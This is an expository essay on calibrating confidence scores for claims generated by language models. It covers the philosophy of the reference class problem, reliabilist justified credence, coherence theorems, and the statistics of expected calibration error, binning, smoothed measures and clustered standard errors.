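A calibration test yields truth rates over many claims, however many groups it covers, but a reader often has to decide whether to rely on a single claim. Suppose a model writes that patients can safely drive two days after a certain operation, and gives the claim a score of 0.8. A patient might reason as follows.

1. Among claims with a score of 0.8, 80% are true.
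2. This claim has a score of 0.8.
3. So I should be 80% confident that it is true.

The conclusion doesn't follow. If the patient knows that only 60% of the model's surgery claims with this score are true, 60% is the more sensible figure. If her surgeon has just told her that the claim is wrong, she should be less confident still. The argument needs a further premise, that nothing else she knows about the claim makes a difference to its chance of being true. Writing K for everything else she knows, the premise is

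P(T = 1 | S = 0.8, K) = P(T = 1 | S = 0.8).

This premise is partly about the reader, so a developer can't establish it by testing the scores alone. Two people who see the same claim and score may be justified in having different levels of confidence because one of them knows more. More often, a reader knows something that might matter, such as the claim's topic, but has no truth rates for it. Then 0.8 may be the best figure she has, but she has no evidence that the topic is irrelevant.

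### The reference class problem

Hans Reichenbach, a philosopher who held that probabilities are frequencies, saw that the probability of a single event depends on the class we put it in. He called this the problem of the reference class. Roth and Tolbert (2025), in *Resolving the Reference Class Problem At Scale*, quote an example about a rodeo. Of the 1,000 people who attended, 10 paid. Ten of the 1,000 were boy scouts, and nine of them paid. Three were Canadians, and two of them paid. Alfred is the only Canadian scout. The chance that he didn't pay is 99% if we class him with everyone who attended, 10% with the scouts and 33% with the Canadians.

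(The numbers in this example actually settle the question. Nine scouts and two Canadians make 11 payers unless someone is both, but only 10 people paid, so Alfred must have. If 20 people had paid, the figures would fit either answer.)

Reichenbach advised using the narrowest class with reliable statistics. That doesn't help with Alfred, because neither the scouts nor the Canadians contain the other group, and he is the only Canadian scout. Wesley Salmon later proposed using a homogeneous class, meaning one whose rate would not change if it were divided further. Roth and Tolbert point out that nobody can confirm homogeneity from a finite amount of data, since it concerns every possible division.

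Alan Hájek (2007), in *The Reference Class Problem Is Your Problem Too*, argued that the problem affects theories that equate probabilities with frequencies, and also any theory that treats probabilities as degrees of belief and says anything about which degrees of belief a person ought to have. He distinguished the metaphysical question of which class gives an event its true probability from the epistemological question of which of the event's conditional probabilities a person should act on. He thought we could dismiss the first by accepting that every probability is relative to some condition, but he conceded that the second remains.

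For most generated claims, only the epistemological question matters. The claim that patients can safely drive after two days is already either true or false, and the patient wants to know how confident to be in it. *The Reference Class Problem and Probabilities in the Individual Case* (2023), which discusses medical predictions, makes the similar point that calling a probability a credence (a degree of belief) doesn't solve anything until we know which objective facts should constrain it.

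### Whether a calibrated score has a fixed meaning

Calibration within groups may not supply the missing premise. In debates about the fairness of risk-scoring algorithms, many writers say that if scores are calibrated within each race, a given score means the same thing whatever a person's race. Hu (2024), in *Does calibration mean what they say it means*, calls this the Same Meaning picture and argues that it assumes an answer to the reference class problem without defending one.

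In Hu's example, an algorithm gives everyone in eight groups of equal size a score of 8, meaning a probability of 0.8. The table shows how often the predicted outcome occurs in each group.

| | Black, aged 35 | Black, aged 20 | White, aged 35 | White, aged 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Male | 0.8 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.9 |
| Female | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.7 |

The score is calibrated for each race, each age and each combination of the two, but the rate is 0.925 for men and 0.675 for women. Emily is a white woman aged 20. Her probability is 0.8 if we class her by race or age, 0.675 if we class her by sex, and 0.7 if we use all three. Calibration by race therefore doesn't determine what her score means for her. It would only if race were the right reference class for Emily and everyone else, in which case no further fact about anyone's age, sex or health could change the probability.

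Hu adds that a general method for choosing the right class wouldn't rescue the Same Meaning picture. Anyone with such a method could look up the rate in each person's class directly, and would no longer need calibration to assure them of what the scores mean.

Hu considers two replies. Defenders of calibration might say they are talking only about averages, meaning that a man and a woman drawn at random from those with the same score have the same expected probability. Hu accepts this but finds it little comfort to the people being scored, who receive scores as individuals and not as the average member of a group. Defenders might instead say, as she takes Brian Hedden to, that calibration protects people from being treated unfairly because they belong to a particular group. She answers that this again picks out one group without argument. If a judge acts on a score alone, the statistics don't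 show whether the judge treated someone as a woman, as a 20-year-old or as both.

The reply about averages is stronger for claims than for people. A publisher who prints a thousand claims scored 0.8 cares how many are false, and judging a claim by an average isn't unfair to the claim, as it could be to a person. But a patient who relies on one claim is in the same position as someone trying to interpret Emily's score.

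Hu's table contains a rate for every combination of the three properties, so someone who has the whole table and knows all of Emily's listed properties should use 0.7, by Reichenbach's rule. The example still shows that calibration by race and age does not provide that number. The choice is harder when the narrow rate is missing or other properties might matter. Hu notes that a lack of information may force people to settle on some class, but doesn't make it a good choice.

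### Reconciling two sets of scores

Roth and Tolbert accept that data can't settle the probability of a single event, but argue that the problem shrinks when a method makes many predictions. They rely on a theorem from *Reconciling Individual Probability Forecasts* (Roth, Tolbert and Weinstein, 2023). They treat the individual predictions as a hypothesis, rather than choosing a class and giving its rate to each member. The hypothesis is false if the predictions' average over a large group differs from the observed rate in that group.

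Suppose two methods score the same 10,000 claims, and their scores differ by more than 0.1 on 2,000 of them. Method A gives the higher score on 1,200 of those 2,000, where its scores average 0.80 and method B's average 0.60. An evaluator finds that 65% of the 1,200 claims are true, so A's scores for them are too high by 0.15 on average. Subtracting 0.15 from each of these scores lowers A's mean squared error by 0.15² = 0.0225 on the 1,200 claims, and by 0.0027 over all 10,000. The evaluator then looks for another large group of claims on which the methods disagree and repeats the correction.

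The general argument has four steps.

1. Suppose the methods differ by more than ε on at least a fraction ε of the claims. Divide these claims according to which method gives the higher score. One of the two parts contains at least a fraction ε/2 of all the claims.
2. In that part, the average scores differ by more than ε. Whatever the truth rate is, at least one average must miss it by more than ε/2.
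3. Correcting that method lowers its mean squared error by at least an amount proportional to ε³.
4. The corrections must end, for the same reason as in multicalibration, and they end only when the methods differ by more than ε on fewer than a fraction ε of the claims.

Roth and Tolbert give an example with two models whose squared errors start at no more than 0.1. To make the models agree to within 0.05 on 95% of cases, with 95% confidence, the procedure would need about 800 rounds and 34,000 labelled examples. These figures are rough because the formulas behind them omit constant factors. The number of examples doesn't depend on how complicated the models are or how much information they use about each case.

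The theorem guarantees that the scoring methods will agree, but it doesn't guarantee that their scores will be right. Roth and colleagues compare a world in which every day has a 50% chance of rain with one in which God chose the rainy days at random before time began. In the second world, the probability of rain on each day is 0 or 1, but no record of the weather could distinguish the two worlds. Also, if two scoring methods give the same high scores to a popular myth, there is no disagreement to reconcile, so the procedure leaves the error in place.

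The theorem also doesn't guarantee agreement about every individual. Roth and colleagues imagine that two models agree on 99% of people, but someone called Kasey is in the other 1%. They say that because such cases are rare, an institution can send them to experts, or give Kasey the benefit of the doubt by using whichever prediction favours him. This is a useful way to handle his case, but it doesn't determine his probability. The same policy would make sense for claims. A system could show a claim's score when two reconciled methods agree and send the claim to a person when they don't.

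### Denying that there is a problem

Höltgen (2026), in *A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions*, argues that the reference class problem isn't really a problem. On this account, every probability is the output of a prediction method, which selects some features of a situation and turns them into a number. Even the 1/6 probability of each face of a die comes from a method that doesn't take into account how the player throws it. In the 1960s, Edward Thorp and Claude Shannon built a device that predicted roulette better than the usual equal odds by using information those odds leave out.

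Since no event has a true probability to discover, Höltgen asks when predicted probabilities are useful. He calls predictions calibrated on a set of events if they add up to the number of events in the set that occur. The predictions don't have to be equal. Scores of 0.6, 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9 add up to 3, so they are calibrated on a set of four claims if three of the claims are true.

Such predictions help with decisions if they are calibrated on sets of events that matter equally to the person using them. Suppose carrying an umbrella causes one unit of inconvenience on a dry day and none on a wet day, while going without one causes three units on a wet day and none on a dry day. If the probability of rain is p, the expected inconvenience is 1 − p with the umbrella and 3p without it, so carrying the umbrella is better when p is above 0.25. If the forecasts are calibrated both on the days above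 this threshold and on the days below it, the total inconvenience will equal the total expected from the forecasts.

Höltgen thinks people should choose a prediction method they can expect to be calibrated on the sets they care about, which differ from person to person. He applies this to Angelina Jolie, whose doctors told her she had an 87% risk of breast cancer, presumably based on statistics about women with a particular gene mutation. He thinks she was right to treat the number as her own risk, as long as she recognized that it depended on the doctors' method and wasn't a property they had discovered in her.

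This answers the metaphysical question much as Hájek did. Höltgen adds that even a complete description of the condition doesn't determine the number, because two mortality tables may give different rates for the same kind of person. But anyone who asks which set to care about faces the epistemological question again. The patient who wants to know whether she can drive will make this decision once. Her claim belongs both to the set of all claims scored 0.8 and to the set of surgery claims scored 0.8, and her stake in the answer doesn't determine which rate she should use. Höltgen recognizes that single decisions are harder. He recommends judging policies instead, and says that calibration is too much to hope for on a set of only a few grave decisions.

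He thinks good calibration in the past gives some reason to trust the next prediction. If a method's average error over a large population is 0.2, then at most about 10% of possible samples of 200 predictions, and 0.4% of samples of 500, would show an average error below 0.05. A serious error would therefore show up in most large samples. This assumes that the sample isn't biased towards easier cases, and it doesn't establish whether the next claim is typical of the population.

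Höltgen's account and the reconciliation theorem are compatible. Two methods may both be calibrated on the sets a person cares about and still disagree about many individual claims. Höltgen would allow her to use either. The theorem shows that if the methods often disagree by a large amount, she could use those disagreements to make at least one of them more accurate.

### Justified confidence

Some philosophers would change the conclusion of the patient's argument. They ask whether 0.8 is a justified degree of confidence in this claim, rather than whether it is the correct probability. According to reliabilism, which Alvin Goldman developed, a belief is justified if it comes from a process that tends to produce a high ratio of true beliefs to false ones, so a justified belief can still be false. But this definition doesn't directly apply to a confidence of 0.8, which is neither true nor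 false.

Jeff Dunn (2015), in *Reliability for Degrees of Belief*, proposes calibration as the counterpart of a high ratio of truths. A process is reliable if, for example, about 80% of the propositions it assigns a confidence of 0.8 are true. Weng Hong Tang (2016), in *Reliability Theories of Justified Credence*, looks at a person's grounds instead. A confidence of 0.8 is justified if the objective probability that the proposition is true, given grounds of that type, is about 0.8. The patient's ground might be that the model gave the claim a score of 0.8.

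In *What Is Justified Credence?*, Richard Pettigrew argues that Dunn's and Tang's theories count the same credences as justified, but that neither explains why anyone should want justified credences. The value of calibration alone isn't obvious, since even a constant score can be calibrated. Pettigrew instead connects justification to accuracy, though he argues that his theory also counts the same credences as justified.

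All such theories face the *generality problem*, which Earl Conee and Richard Feldman raised against Goldman's version. The process that produces any belief fits many descriptions, some of which cover reliable processes while others don't. The process behind the patient's confidence can be described as trusting the model's scores or as trusting its scores on surgery. If the truth rates at 0.8 are 80% overall and 60% for surgery, her confidence is justified under the broad description but not under the narrow one. If the description is so narrow that it covers only this claim, the truth rate is 0 or 1, and no confidence in between could be justified. Tang's grounds have the same problem, because "the model scored it 0.8" and "the model scored it 0.8 and it concerns surgery" both accurately describe what the patient is relying on.

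A type of process is therefore a kind of reference class. With software, a developer can specify exactly which computation turns a claim into a score, but someone still has to specify which claims to include, because the same computation can be calibrated on one mix of claims and overconfident on another.

### Whether calibration is a standard of rationality

An older debate was about whether rational people must have calibrated opinions, or at least aim for them. Van Fraassen (1983), in *Calibration: A Frequency Justification for Personal Probability*, set out to defend the view that a statement like "rain is 80% likely" is about frequencies. In the simplest version, the speaker places the day in a reference class and estimates how often it rains on days in that class.

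John Maynard Keynes asked why probabilities formed in this way should obey the rules of probability. Van Fraassen gives an example in which they don't. Someone in Toronto reads in an almanac that about one day in five has precipitation, so he gives precipitation a probability of 1/5. He then looks outside, sees a cold, overcast December day, and gives snow a probability of 1/3. Snow is a kind of precipitation, so it can't be more likely than precipitation. The mistake comes from using different reference classes for the two questions.

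Van Fraassen doesn't lay down rules for choosing the class. He compares opinions to decisions, which we can judge by whether they were reasonable at the time or by whether events vindicated them. A decision is unreasonable if it could never be vindicated. Bayesians, who treat probabilities as degrees of belief, had already used this idea by showing that anyone who breaks the rules of probability will accept a set of bets that is certain to lose money. Van Fraassen uses calibration instead of winning bets as the test of vindication. An opinion is vindicated if it matches the actual frequencies, and unreasonable if no possible course of events could make it match.

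His argument that calibration is the right kind of success uses a lemma. Suppose a forecaster divides days into non-overlapping classes and each day announces the frequency of rain in that day's class. If the announced frequencies are right for the days in question, the forecaster is perfectly calibrated. For example, the days on which he announces 0.3 make up one or more whole classes, each with rain on 30% of its days, so it rains on 30% of those days overall.

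The test has to treat different questions separately. In another of his examples, a forecaster answers the same three questions on each of 100 days.

| Question | Announced probability | Days on which the answer was yes |
|---|---|---|
| Will it rain? | 0.3 | 0 |
| Will it rain or snow? | 0.5 | 50 |
| Will it rain, snow or hail? | 0.3 | 60 |

The forecaster gave 0.3 to 200 propositions, of which 60 were true, and 0.5 to 100 propositions, of which 50 were true. His forecasts are perfectly calibrated when all 300 are pooled. But they are irrational, because he rated rain, snow or hail less likely than rain or snow, which is impossible. If each question is tested separately, no weather could vindicate his forecasts by matching them, because the proportion of days with rain, snow or hail is never smaller than the proportion with rain or snow. Van Fraassen argues that opinions could be vindicated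 in this stricter sense exactly when they obey the rules of probability.

The argument gives calibration only a limited role in rationality. It rules out combinations of opinions that can't fit together, but it doesn't single out any particular probability. Someone who gives rain a probability of 0.2 and someone who gives it 0.9 could each turn out to be calibrated. Van Fraassen accepts this, since he thinks reason leaves room for personal choice: "Rationality is only bridled irrationality." His argument therefore can't supply the patient's missing premise.

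Dawid's theorem shows that a coherent forecaster, one whose probabilities obey the rules of probability, must expect to be calibrated if he learns each outcome before making his next forecast. This expectation is the forecaster's own and doesn't guarantee that he will be calibrated. Suppose one forecaster is certain that each day has an independent 70% chance of rain and another is certain that the chance is 30%. Both are coherent, and each gives probability 1 to being calibrated in the long run, but at least one of them must be wrong.

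Dawid called the implications for the theory of coherence "destructive". Suppose it rains on only 400 of the first 1,000 days. According to the first forecaster's own probabilities, the chance of so few wet days is less than one in 10⁸⁰, yet he must be certain that his forecasts will match the frequencies in the end. He could avoid this by starting with some doubt about the 70% and learning from the record, but he would then be just as certain that these more flexible forecasts will be calibrated in the long run. A coherent forecaster cannot suspect that his whole way of forecasting is miscalibrated. Gordon Belot's *Failure of Calibration Is Typical* (2013) strengthens the worry by showing that, in a topological sense of "typical", any forecasting system fails to be calibrated on typical sequences of outcomes.

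*The Calibration Question* replies that people who treat probabilities as personal opinions can attribute a bad run to luck, but should weigh this against the possibility that their knowledge was inadequate. This is reasonable for ten bad days. After 1,000, luck is still logically possible, but few people would find it a good explanation. In any case, Dawid's theorem doesn't give even this private assurance to a model that makes 30 claims in one answer, because the model usually gets no feedback on whether the first was true before it scores the second.

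Teddy Seidenfeld (1985), in *Calibration, Coherence, and Scoring Rules*, raised three objections to using calibration to decide whose probabilities are better. One concerns connected questions. Suppose a model makes ten claims about a chemist, and all ten are true if a certain archive describes her and false if it describes her sister. If the chance that the archive describes her is 80%, each claim deserves a score of 0.8. But the truth rate for the ten will be either 100% or 0%, and together they may provide no more evidence about calibration than one claim would. Adjusting the model's scores to match that truth rate would make them worse.

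Another objection follows from Dawid's theorem, which shows that every coherent forecaster is sure their own forecasts will be calibrated in the long run. The prospect of calibration therefore gives them no reason to prefer someone else's opinions.

Seidenfeld argued that, in the short run, a calibration score rewards forecasters for ignoring what they know. Suppose a forecaster has to assign probabilities to ten unrelated claims. She believes that five of them each have a 90% chance of being true and that the other five each have a 50% chance. She can report these probabilities or report 70% for all ten.

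| Scores she reports | Expected ECE | Expected mean squared error |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 for five claims, 0.5 for the other five | 0.15 | 0.17 |
| 0.7 for all ten claims | 0.10 | 0.21 |

Her own probabilities give her a better expected calibration score if she reports 0.7 for everything. The truth rate over ten claims is more predictable than the rates over two sets of five, so it is likely to be closer to the announced number. Squared error doesn't create this incentive because it is "strictly proper", Williams and Pettigrew's term for a measure under which anyone expects their own probability to be more accurate than any other.

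With thousands of claims in each group, the expected ECE is close to zero whichever scores she reports, so the incentive to be vague almost disappears. But she gets no better calibration score for being specific either. A developer who tunes a scoring method only for low ECE on a small test may therefore favour broad reference classes, even when the method has enough information to use narrower ones. The patient deciding whether to drive could then see a score of 0.7 on a claim that the method had enough information to score at 0.5.

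## Exact and approximate calibration

Even perfectly calibrated scores rarely match the truth rates found in a test exactly. If 100 unrelated claims each have an 80% chance of being true, the probability that exactly 80 are true is about 10%. An evaluator therefore has to decide how to measure the gap between scores and truth rates, and how much of the gap to attribute to chance.

### Why nobody can check exact equality

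The definition compares each score with the truth rate among claims that have exactly that score. If a model writes its confidence as a round percentage, many claims share a score. But a score computed from token probabilities can take almost any value between 0 and 1, so a test of 1,000 claims may contain 1,000 different scores. Each truth rate then comes from a single claim, so it must be 0 or 1. A score of 0.8137 differs from that rate by 0.1863 if the claim is true and by 0.8137 if it is false, and neither difference shows whether claims with that score are true 81.37% of the time.

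Collecting more claims doesn't help to estimate the truth rate at a given score if the new claims all have other scores. *A Unifying Theory of Distance from Calibration* (Błasiok, Gopalan and colleagues, 2022) gives this as one reason why nobody can, in general, estimate the exact calibration error from a finite sample. Evaluators instead assume that claims with similar scores have similar truth rates. *Verified Uncertainty Calibration* (Kumar, Liang and Ma, 2019) points out that evaluators can't verify this assumption in practice.

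A developer can avoid the assumption by limiting the system to a few scores. Kumar and colleagues fit a curve to the raw scores, sort the fitted values into bins, and give every claim in a bin that bin's average fitted value. With 20 possible scores, for example, an evaluator can collect many claims at each one. Claims in the same bin no longer have different scores, which can raise the mean squared error, but only slightly if there are many bins.

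### Expected calibration error

The usual measure, ECE, sorts claims into bins by score and averages the gaps:

ECE = Σ_b (n_b / N) × |t_b − s_b|.

Here n_b is the number of claims in bin b, N is the total number of claims, t_b is the bin's truth rate and s_b is its mean score. In the following test of 1,000 claims, every claim in a bin has the same score.

| Score | Claims | True | Truth rate | Gap | Share × gap |
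|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 10 | 6 | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.005 |
| 0.3 | 90 | 27 | 0.30 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 200 | 110 | 0.55 | 0.05 | 0.010 |
| 0.7 | 300 | 195 | 0.65 | 0.05 | 0.015 |
| 0.9 | 400 | 340 | 0.85 | 0.05 | 0.020 |

The last column adds up to an ECE of 0.05. The ten claims scored 0.1 are badly miscalibrated, with a gap of 0.5, but they add only 0.005 to the ECE because they make up 1% of the claims.

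Other ways of combining the gaps give those ten claims more influence. The average squared gap is 0.00475, and its square root, also commonly used, is about 0.069. The ten claims account for a tenth of the ECE but more than half of the average squared gap. The maximum gap is 0.5 and depends only on these ten claims. This measure is useful when any unreliable score is dangerous, but it is the most affected by chance, because the largest gap often comes from a bin with few claims.

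ECE doesn't show whether scores are too high or too low. *ConfidenceBench* (2026), a test of recent models including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.6, therefore also reports the mean score minus the overall truth rate. In the example, the difference is 0.698 − 0.678 = 0.02, so the scores are slightly overconfident on average. Putting all 1,000 claims in one bin would also give an ECE of 0.02, because the underconfident claims would cancel some of the overconfidence.

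### Choosing the bins

*Equal-width* bins divide the range from 0 to 1 into intervals of the same size, usually ten. *Equal-count* bins each hold about the same number of claims. The two can give different results when most scores fall in a narrow range. Suppose 400 of 1,000 claims have a score of 0.92 and 98% of them are true, another 400 have a score of 0.98 and 92% of them are true, and the other 200 have lower scores that match their truth rates. With ten equal-width bins, the 800 high-scored claims share a bin whose mean score and truth rate are both 0.95, so the gap in that bin is zero. With ten equal-count bins, the two groups fall in separate bins, and the ECE is at least 0.048.

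Equal-count bins can separate claims with identical scores. If 600 claims all have a score of 0.95, bins of 100 split them up, and the order of the list determines which claim goes in which bin. The bins' truth rates then differ by chance, which adds to the expected calibration error (ECE).

Language models often produce such clusters. *Rescaling confidence* (2026), a study of how the scale a model uses affects its stated confidence, found that most scores on a 0–100 scale were one of two or three values, such as 95 and 100. For GPT-5.2 on the multiple-choice exam MMLU, ECE differed by up to about 13% in relative terms between 10 and 20 bins, because changing the number of bins moved large groups of claims across a boundary. When many scores sit exactly on a boundary, ECE also depends on which of the two bins includes that boundary. Michael and colleagues used ten equal bins and an eleventh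 for scores of exactly 1, so that claims of complete certainty had their own truth rate.

Ten bins are a common default. *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025), which tests models' forecasts of real events, acknowledges that its exact definition of ECE can't be computed in practice and substitutes a ten-bin estimate. *Human-Alignment, Calibration, and Activation Patterns in Large Language Model Uncertainty* (2026) instead uses ECESweep, a method that adds bins for as long as the truth rate keeps rising from each bin to the next. This avoids very small bins with erratic truth rates, but it assumes that claims with higher scores are true more often. For the claims scored 0.92 and 0.98, it would stop before separating the two groups and so miss some of the error.

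### Error that bins hide and error that they add

Kumar and colleagues prove that the binned calibration error is never larger than the true error and is usually smaller, because the gap between two averages is never larger than the average of the gaps. They also show that for any set of bins fixed in advance, there are claims whose binned error is zero although their true error is at least 0.49, because half the scores in each bin are far too high and the other half far too low.

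They found a milder case in an image classifier whose confidence they had recalibrated with a fitted curve. Its calibration error, measured on 25,000 images, appeared to be about 0.02 with 15 bins. With more bins it was at least twice as high, and the increase was statistically significant.

However, small bins also add error. Suppose 1,000 independent claims have scores close to 0.8 and are perfectly calibrated. With ten equal-count bins, chance alone makes each bin's truth rate differ from the score by about 0.03 on average, so this is also the expected ECE. With 50 bins of 20 claims, the expected ECE is about 0.07. An ECE of 0.05 on a small test may therefore be due entirely to chance. Two systems' ECEs are also hard to compare unless the tests had similar numbers of claims and bins.

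Meteorologists developed a correction for the squared version. For a bin with n claims, mean score s and truth rate t, the corrected squared gap is

(s − t)² − t(1 − t)/(n − 1).

If 76 of 100 claims scored 0.8 are true, the squared gap is 0.0016 and the correction is about 0.0018. Subtracting the correction leaves a value slightly below zero, so the gap is no larger than chance would typically produce. Kumar and colleagues prove that the number of labelled claims needed grows in proportion to the number of bins without the correction, but only to the square root of that number with it. Going from 10 bins to 1,000 would then require about 10 times as many labels rather than 100 times. The correction removes only the error due to chance, so it can't recover miscalibration that cancels out within a bin.

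Splitting existing bins can never lower the uncorrected ECE, but it can lower the miscalibration measure that Kalai and Vempala use in their bound on false statements. Their measure replaces each statement's frequency in the reference text with its bin's average, then compares that average with the statement's own generation probability rather than the bin's average generation probability.

| Generation probabilities | Miscalibration with one bin | Miscalibration with a bin for each probability in use |
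|---|---|---|
| 0.5, 0.3, 0.2, 0 | 0.30 | 0 |
| 0.249, 0.249, 0.251, 0.251 | 0.002 | 0.302 |

With one bin, the measure is the distance from a uniform distribution, so a nearly uniform model scores better than one that copies the text perfectly. With more bins, the order reverses. Kalai and Vempala chose this measure because it is zero only for calibrated models, whereas a measure that compares averages is zero for every model with one bin.

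### Error that tiny changes create

Suppose half of a system's claims are true and all of them have a score of 0.5, so the ECE is 0. If the scores of the true claims rise to 0.501 and those of the false claims fall to 0.499, the exact ECE jumps to 0.499, because each score is now 0.499 away from the truth rate of the claims that have it. But if one bin covers both scores, the measured ECE is still 0. Błasiok and colleagues use a similar example to show that the result can depend on whether the number of equal-width bins is odd or even. Ten bins have a boundary at 0.5 that separates the two scores, while eleven bins have a middle bin that contains both.

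They propose measuring how far the scores would have to move to become calibrated:

distance from calibration = the smallest average of |S − S′| over all calibrated scores S′ for the same claims.

In the example, moving each score by 0.001 gives every claim a score of 0.5, which is calibrated, so the distance is at most 0.001. *Calibration through the Lens of Indistinguishability* (2025), a survey of calibration theory, notes that moving the scores by an average of ε changes the distance by at most ε.

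The distance is harder to compute than ECE. According to *Computational and Statistical Hardness of Calibration Distance* (2026), computing it exactly is NP-hard in general, so no fast method is known and there probably isn't one. If every claim has a fixed label and equal weight, as in an ordinary test, there is an exact method whose running time can grow with the fourth power of the number of claims.

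A system's scores and labels don't fully determine its distance from calibration, which also depends on which claims can receive different scores. Błasiok and colleagues prove that two systems can have identical scores and labels but distances of roughly α and α², for example 0.1 and 0.01. Any measure that uses only scores and labels must therefore be imprecise by about this much.

Błasiok and colleagues identify several measures that track the distance and can be estimated efficiently from scores and labels. One is the *smooth calibration error*, which is the largest possible value of

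average of w(S) × (T − S),

where the weight w(S) lies between −1 and 1 and can change by no more than the score does. In the example, the weights at 0.499 and 0.501 can differ by at most 0.002, so the errors of the two groups nearly cancel and the result is about 0.0005. Without the limit on how fast w can change, the weights could be −1 and 1, and the result would be the ECE of 0.499.

They suggest that people who prefer bins shift all the boundaries by a random amount and add the bin width to the ECE. The sum is never below the distance from calibration, so a small sum guarantees that the scores are close to calibrated. In the example, eleven bins give 0 + 0.09 = 0.09, and ten give 0.499 + 0.1 = 0.599. Both are valid upper bounds on the distance of 0.001, but neither is informative. Bins 0.003 wide would give 0.003 if one bin contained both scores.

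Recent work on language models has started to report smoothed measures alongside binned ones. *ConfidenceBench* reports a ten-bin ECE and smECE, which replaces the bins with a bell-shaped weighting of nearby scores. Abbasli and colleagues report the same two measures. *Calibration without Ground Truth* (2026) checks its ten equal-width bins against equal-count bins and a smoothed measure.

A measure that changes only slightly when scores change slightly can miss serious problems if people use the scores with a cutoff. Suppose the true claims have a score of 0.499 and the false ones 0.501. The distance from calibration is again at most about 0.001, but a publisher who prints every claim scored above 0.5 would print all the false claims and none of the true ones. Qiao and Zhao (2025), in *Truthfulness of Decision-Theoretic Calibration Measures*, use an example like this to prove that if a measure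 limits the losses of everyone who acts on the scores, and is small for calibrated scores, it must sometimes jump when the scores change slightly. They propose the *step calibration error*, which adds up T − S over all claims scored at or below each cutoff and takes the largest total, ignoring sign. For 1,000 claims, half of them true, the total at a cutoff of 0.499 is 500 × 0.501, or about 250, so the measure detects the problem.

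The distance from calibration is better suited to readers who treat 0.499 and 0.501 as practically the same score. An automatic filter with a fixed cutoff of 0.5 treats them differently, so its developer needs a measure that distinguishes them.

### Sampling error and claims from the same response

If n independent claims have the same score and a truth rate of p, the standard error of the measured rate, which is its typical chance deviation, is

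√(p(1 − p)/n).

For 100 claims with a truth rate of 0.8, the standard error is √(0.16/100) = 0.04. The usual 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side, from about 0.72 to 0.88. A test of this size can't distinguish a calibrated score of 0.8 from one that is overconfident by 0.05.

*Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) argues against such intervals for fewer than a few hundred data points, where the normal approximation behind them can be poor. Even a large test can have bins this small. The problem is worst when the truth rate is near 0 or 1. If all 20 claims in a bin are true, the estimated standard error is zero, and the interval contains only 1. But if the underlying truth rate were 0.83, all 20 claims would still be true about 2.4% of the time.

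Claims from the same response usually aren't independent, because one misunderstanding can make several of them false. Let ρ be the correlation between the truth labels of two such claims, which is 0 if they are independent and 1 if they are always true or false together. If each response contains m claims, then n claims provide as much information about the truth rate as

n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

independent ones. For 100 claims in groups of ten with a correlation of 0.3, the effective number is 100/3.7, or about 27, and the standard error is about 0.077. The 95% interval now runs from about 0.65 to 0.95.

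| Test, with p = 0.8 and ρ = 0.3 | Claims | Effective number | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 responses with 1 claim each | 100 | 100 | 0.040 |
| 10 responses with 10 claims each | 100 | 27 | 0.077 |
| 10 responses with 20 claims each | 200 | 30 | 0.073 |
| 10 responses with 50 claims each | 500 | 32 | 0.071 |

Splitting the same ten responses into five times as many claims barely reduces the standard error, because a response counts as at most 1/ρ independent claims (about 3.3 here), however many it contains. Splitting may also raise the correlation, since two pieces of one sentence are often both true or both false. Collecting more responses, preferably to new prompts, is a better way to make the truth rate more precise.

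*Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) applies the same formula to repeated judgments. When a language model rated the same answer ten times, the ratings provided only as much information as 1.07 to 1.81 independent ratings. Asking the same judge again therefore does little to make truth labels more reliable.

Real tests can contain much less information than their size suggests. *The Exceedance Design Effect* (2026) examined 25,028 partial solutions to 500 questions, where each solution had an estimated chance of success. For the share of solutions whose estimate fell below a certain value, the correlation within questions was 0.495, which made the effective sample size 812. Resampling whole questions suggested about 1,300. The number of solutions per question ranged from 8 to 135, and when groups are unequal, the group size m should be the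 average size of the group that a randomly chosen solution belongs to. Here that was 61, compared with an ordinary average of 50.

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends *clustered standard errors*, which estimate the correlation from the data. The squared standard error for independent claims is increased by

(1/n²) × Σ (T_i − t)(T_j − t),

where t is the overall truth rate and the sum covers every ordered pair of different claims from the same group. On DROP, a reading test with several questions about each passage, Anthropic's models had a clustered standard error about three times the ordinary one. On two other tests the ratios were 1.1 and 1.9. A factor of three means that the test was as informative as one with about a ninth as many independent questions.

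The group should include all claims that share a source of error. If an evaluator samples several responses to each prompt, all the claims made in reply to one prompt belong in the same group. Miller shows that extra samples reduce only the part of the error that comes from randomness in the model's answers. In an example where the model's chance of answering correctly is spread evenly from 0 to 1 across questions, a second answer to each question reduces the variance by a third, but no number of answers can reduce it by more than two-thirds.

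Correlation also inflates ECE. With 100 independent claims in each bin, perfectly calibrated scores of about 0.8 have an expected ECE of about 0.03. If the claims in each bin come in correlated groups of ten, as in the table, the expected ECE is about 0.06. The meteorologists' correction assumes independence too, so it would subtract too little.

ECE has no simple formula for its standard error, so evaluators often use the *bootstrap*, which recalculates the measure on many random resamples of the data. *Calibration without Ground Truth* uses 1,000 resamples for its smoothed measure and warns that the interval may not even contain the original estimate. This probably happens because resampling adds chance variation, which inflates a measure of absolute gaps. For long answers, evaluators should resample whole responses or whole prompts so that correlated claims stay together.

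### How misreporting can lower measured error

Seidenfeld's forecaster could expect a better calibration score on ten claims by hiding what she knew. Testing more claims doesn't always remove this incentive. Hartline, Hu and Wu (2025), in *A Perfectly Truthful Calibration Measure*, consider events whose true probabilities are all different and spread evenly between 1/3 and 2/3. A forecaster who reports them exactly has an ECE of at least 1/3, however many events there are, because each probability is reported only once. Always saying 0.5 gives an expected ECE of only about 0.013 over 1,000 events. Always saying 0.51 is miscalibrated, but it also scores far better than honest reporting.

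Bins and smoothing reduce the difference but don't eliminate the incentive. Hartline and colleagues prove that for ECE, its binned versions, the smooth calibration error and the distance from calibration, replacing every score with the average score never raises the measured error, whatever the outcomes. In the earlier test of 1,000 claims, giving every claim the average score of 0.698 would lower the ECE from 0.05 to 0.02 while discarding all the information in the scores. *Fact-Checking with Large Language Models via Probabilistic Certainty and Consistency* (2026) warns of a similar problem in practice, where uniformly high confidence can produce a deceptively low ECE if most answers are right.

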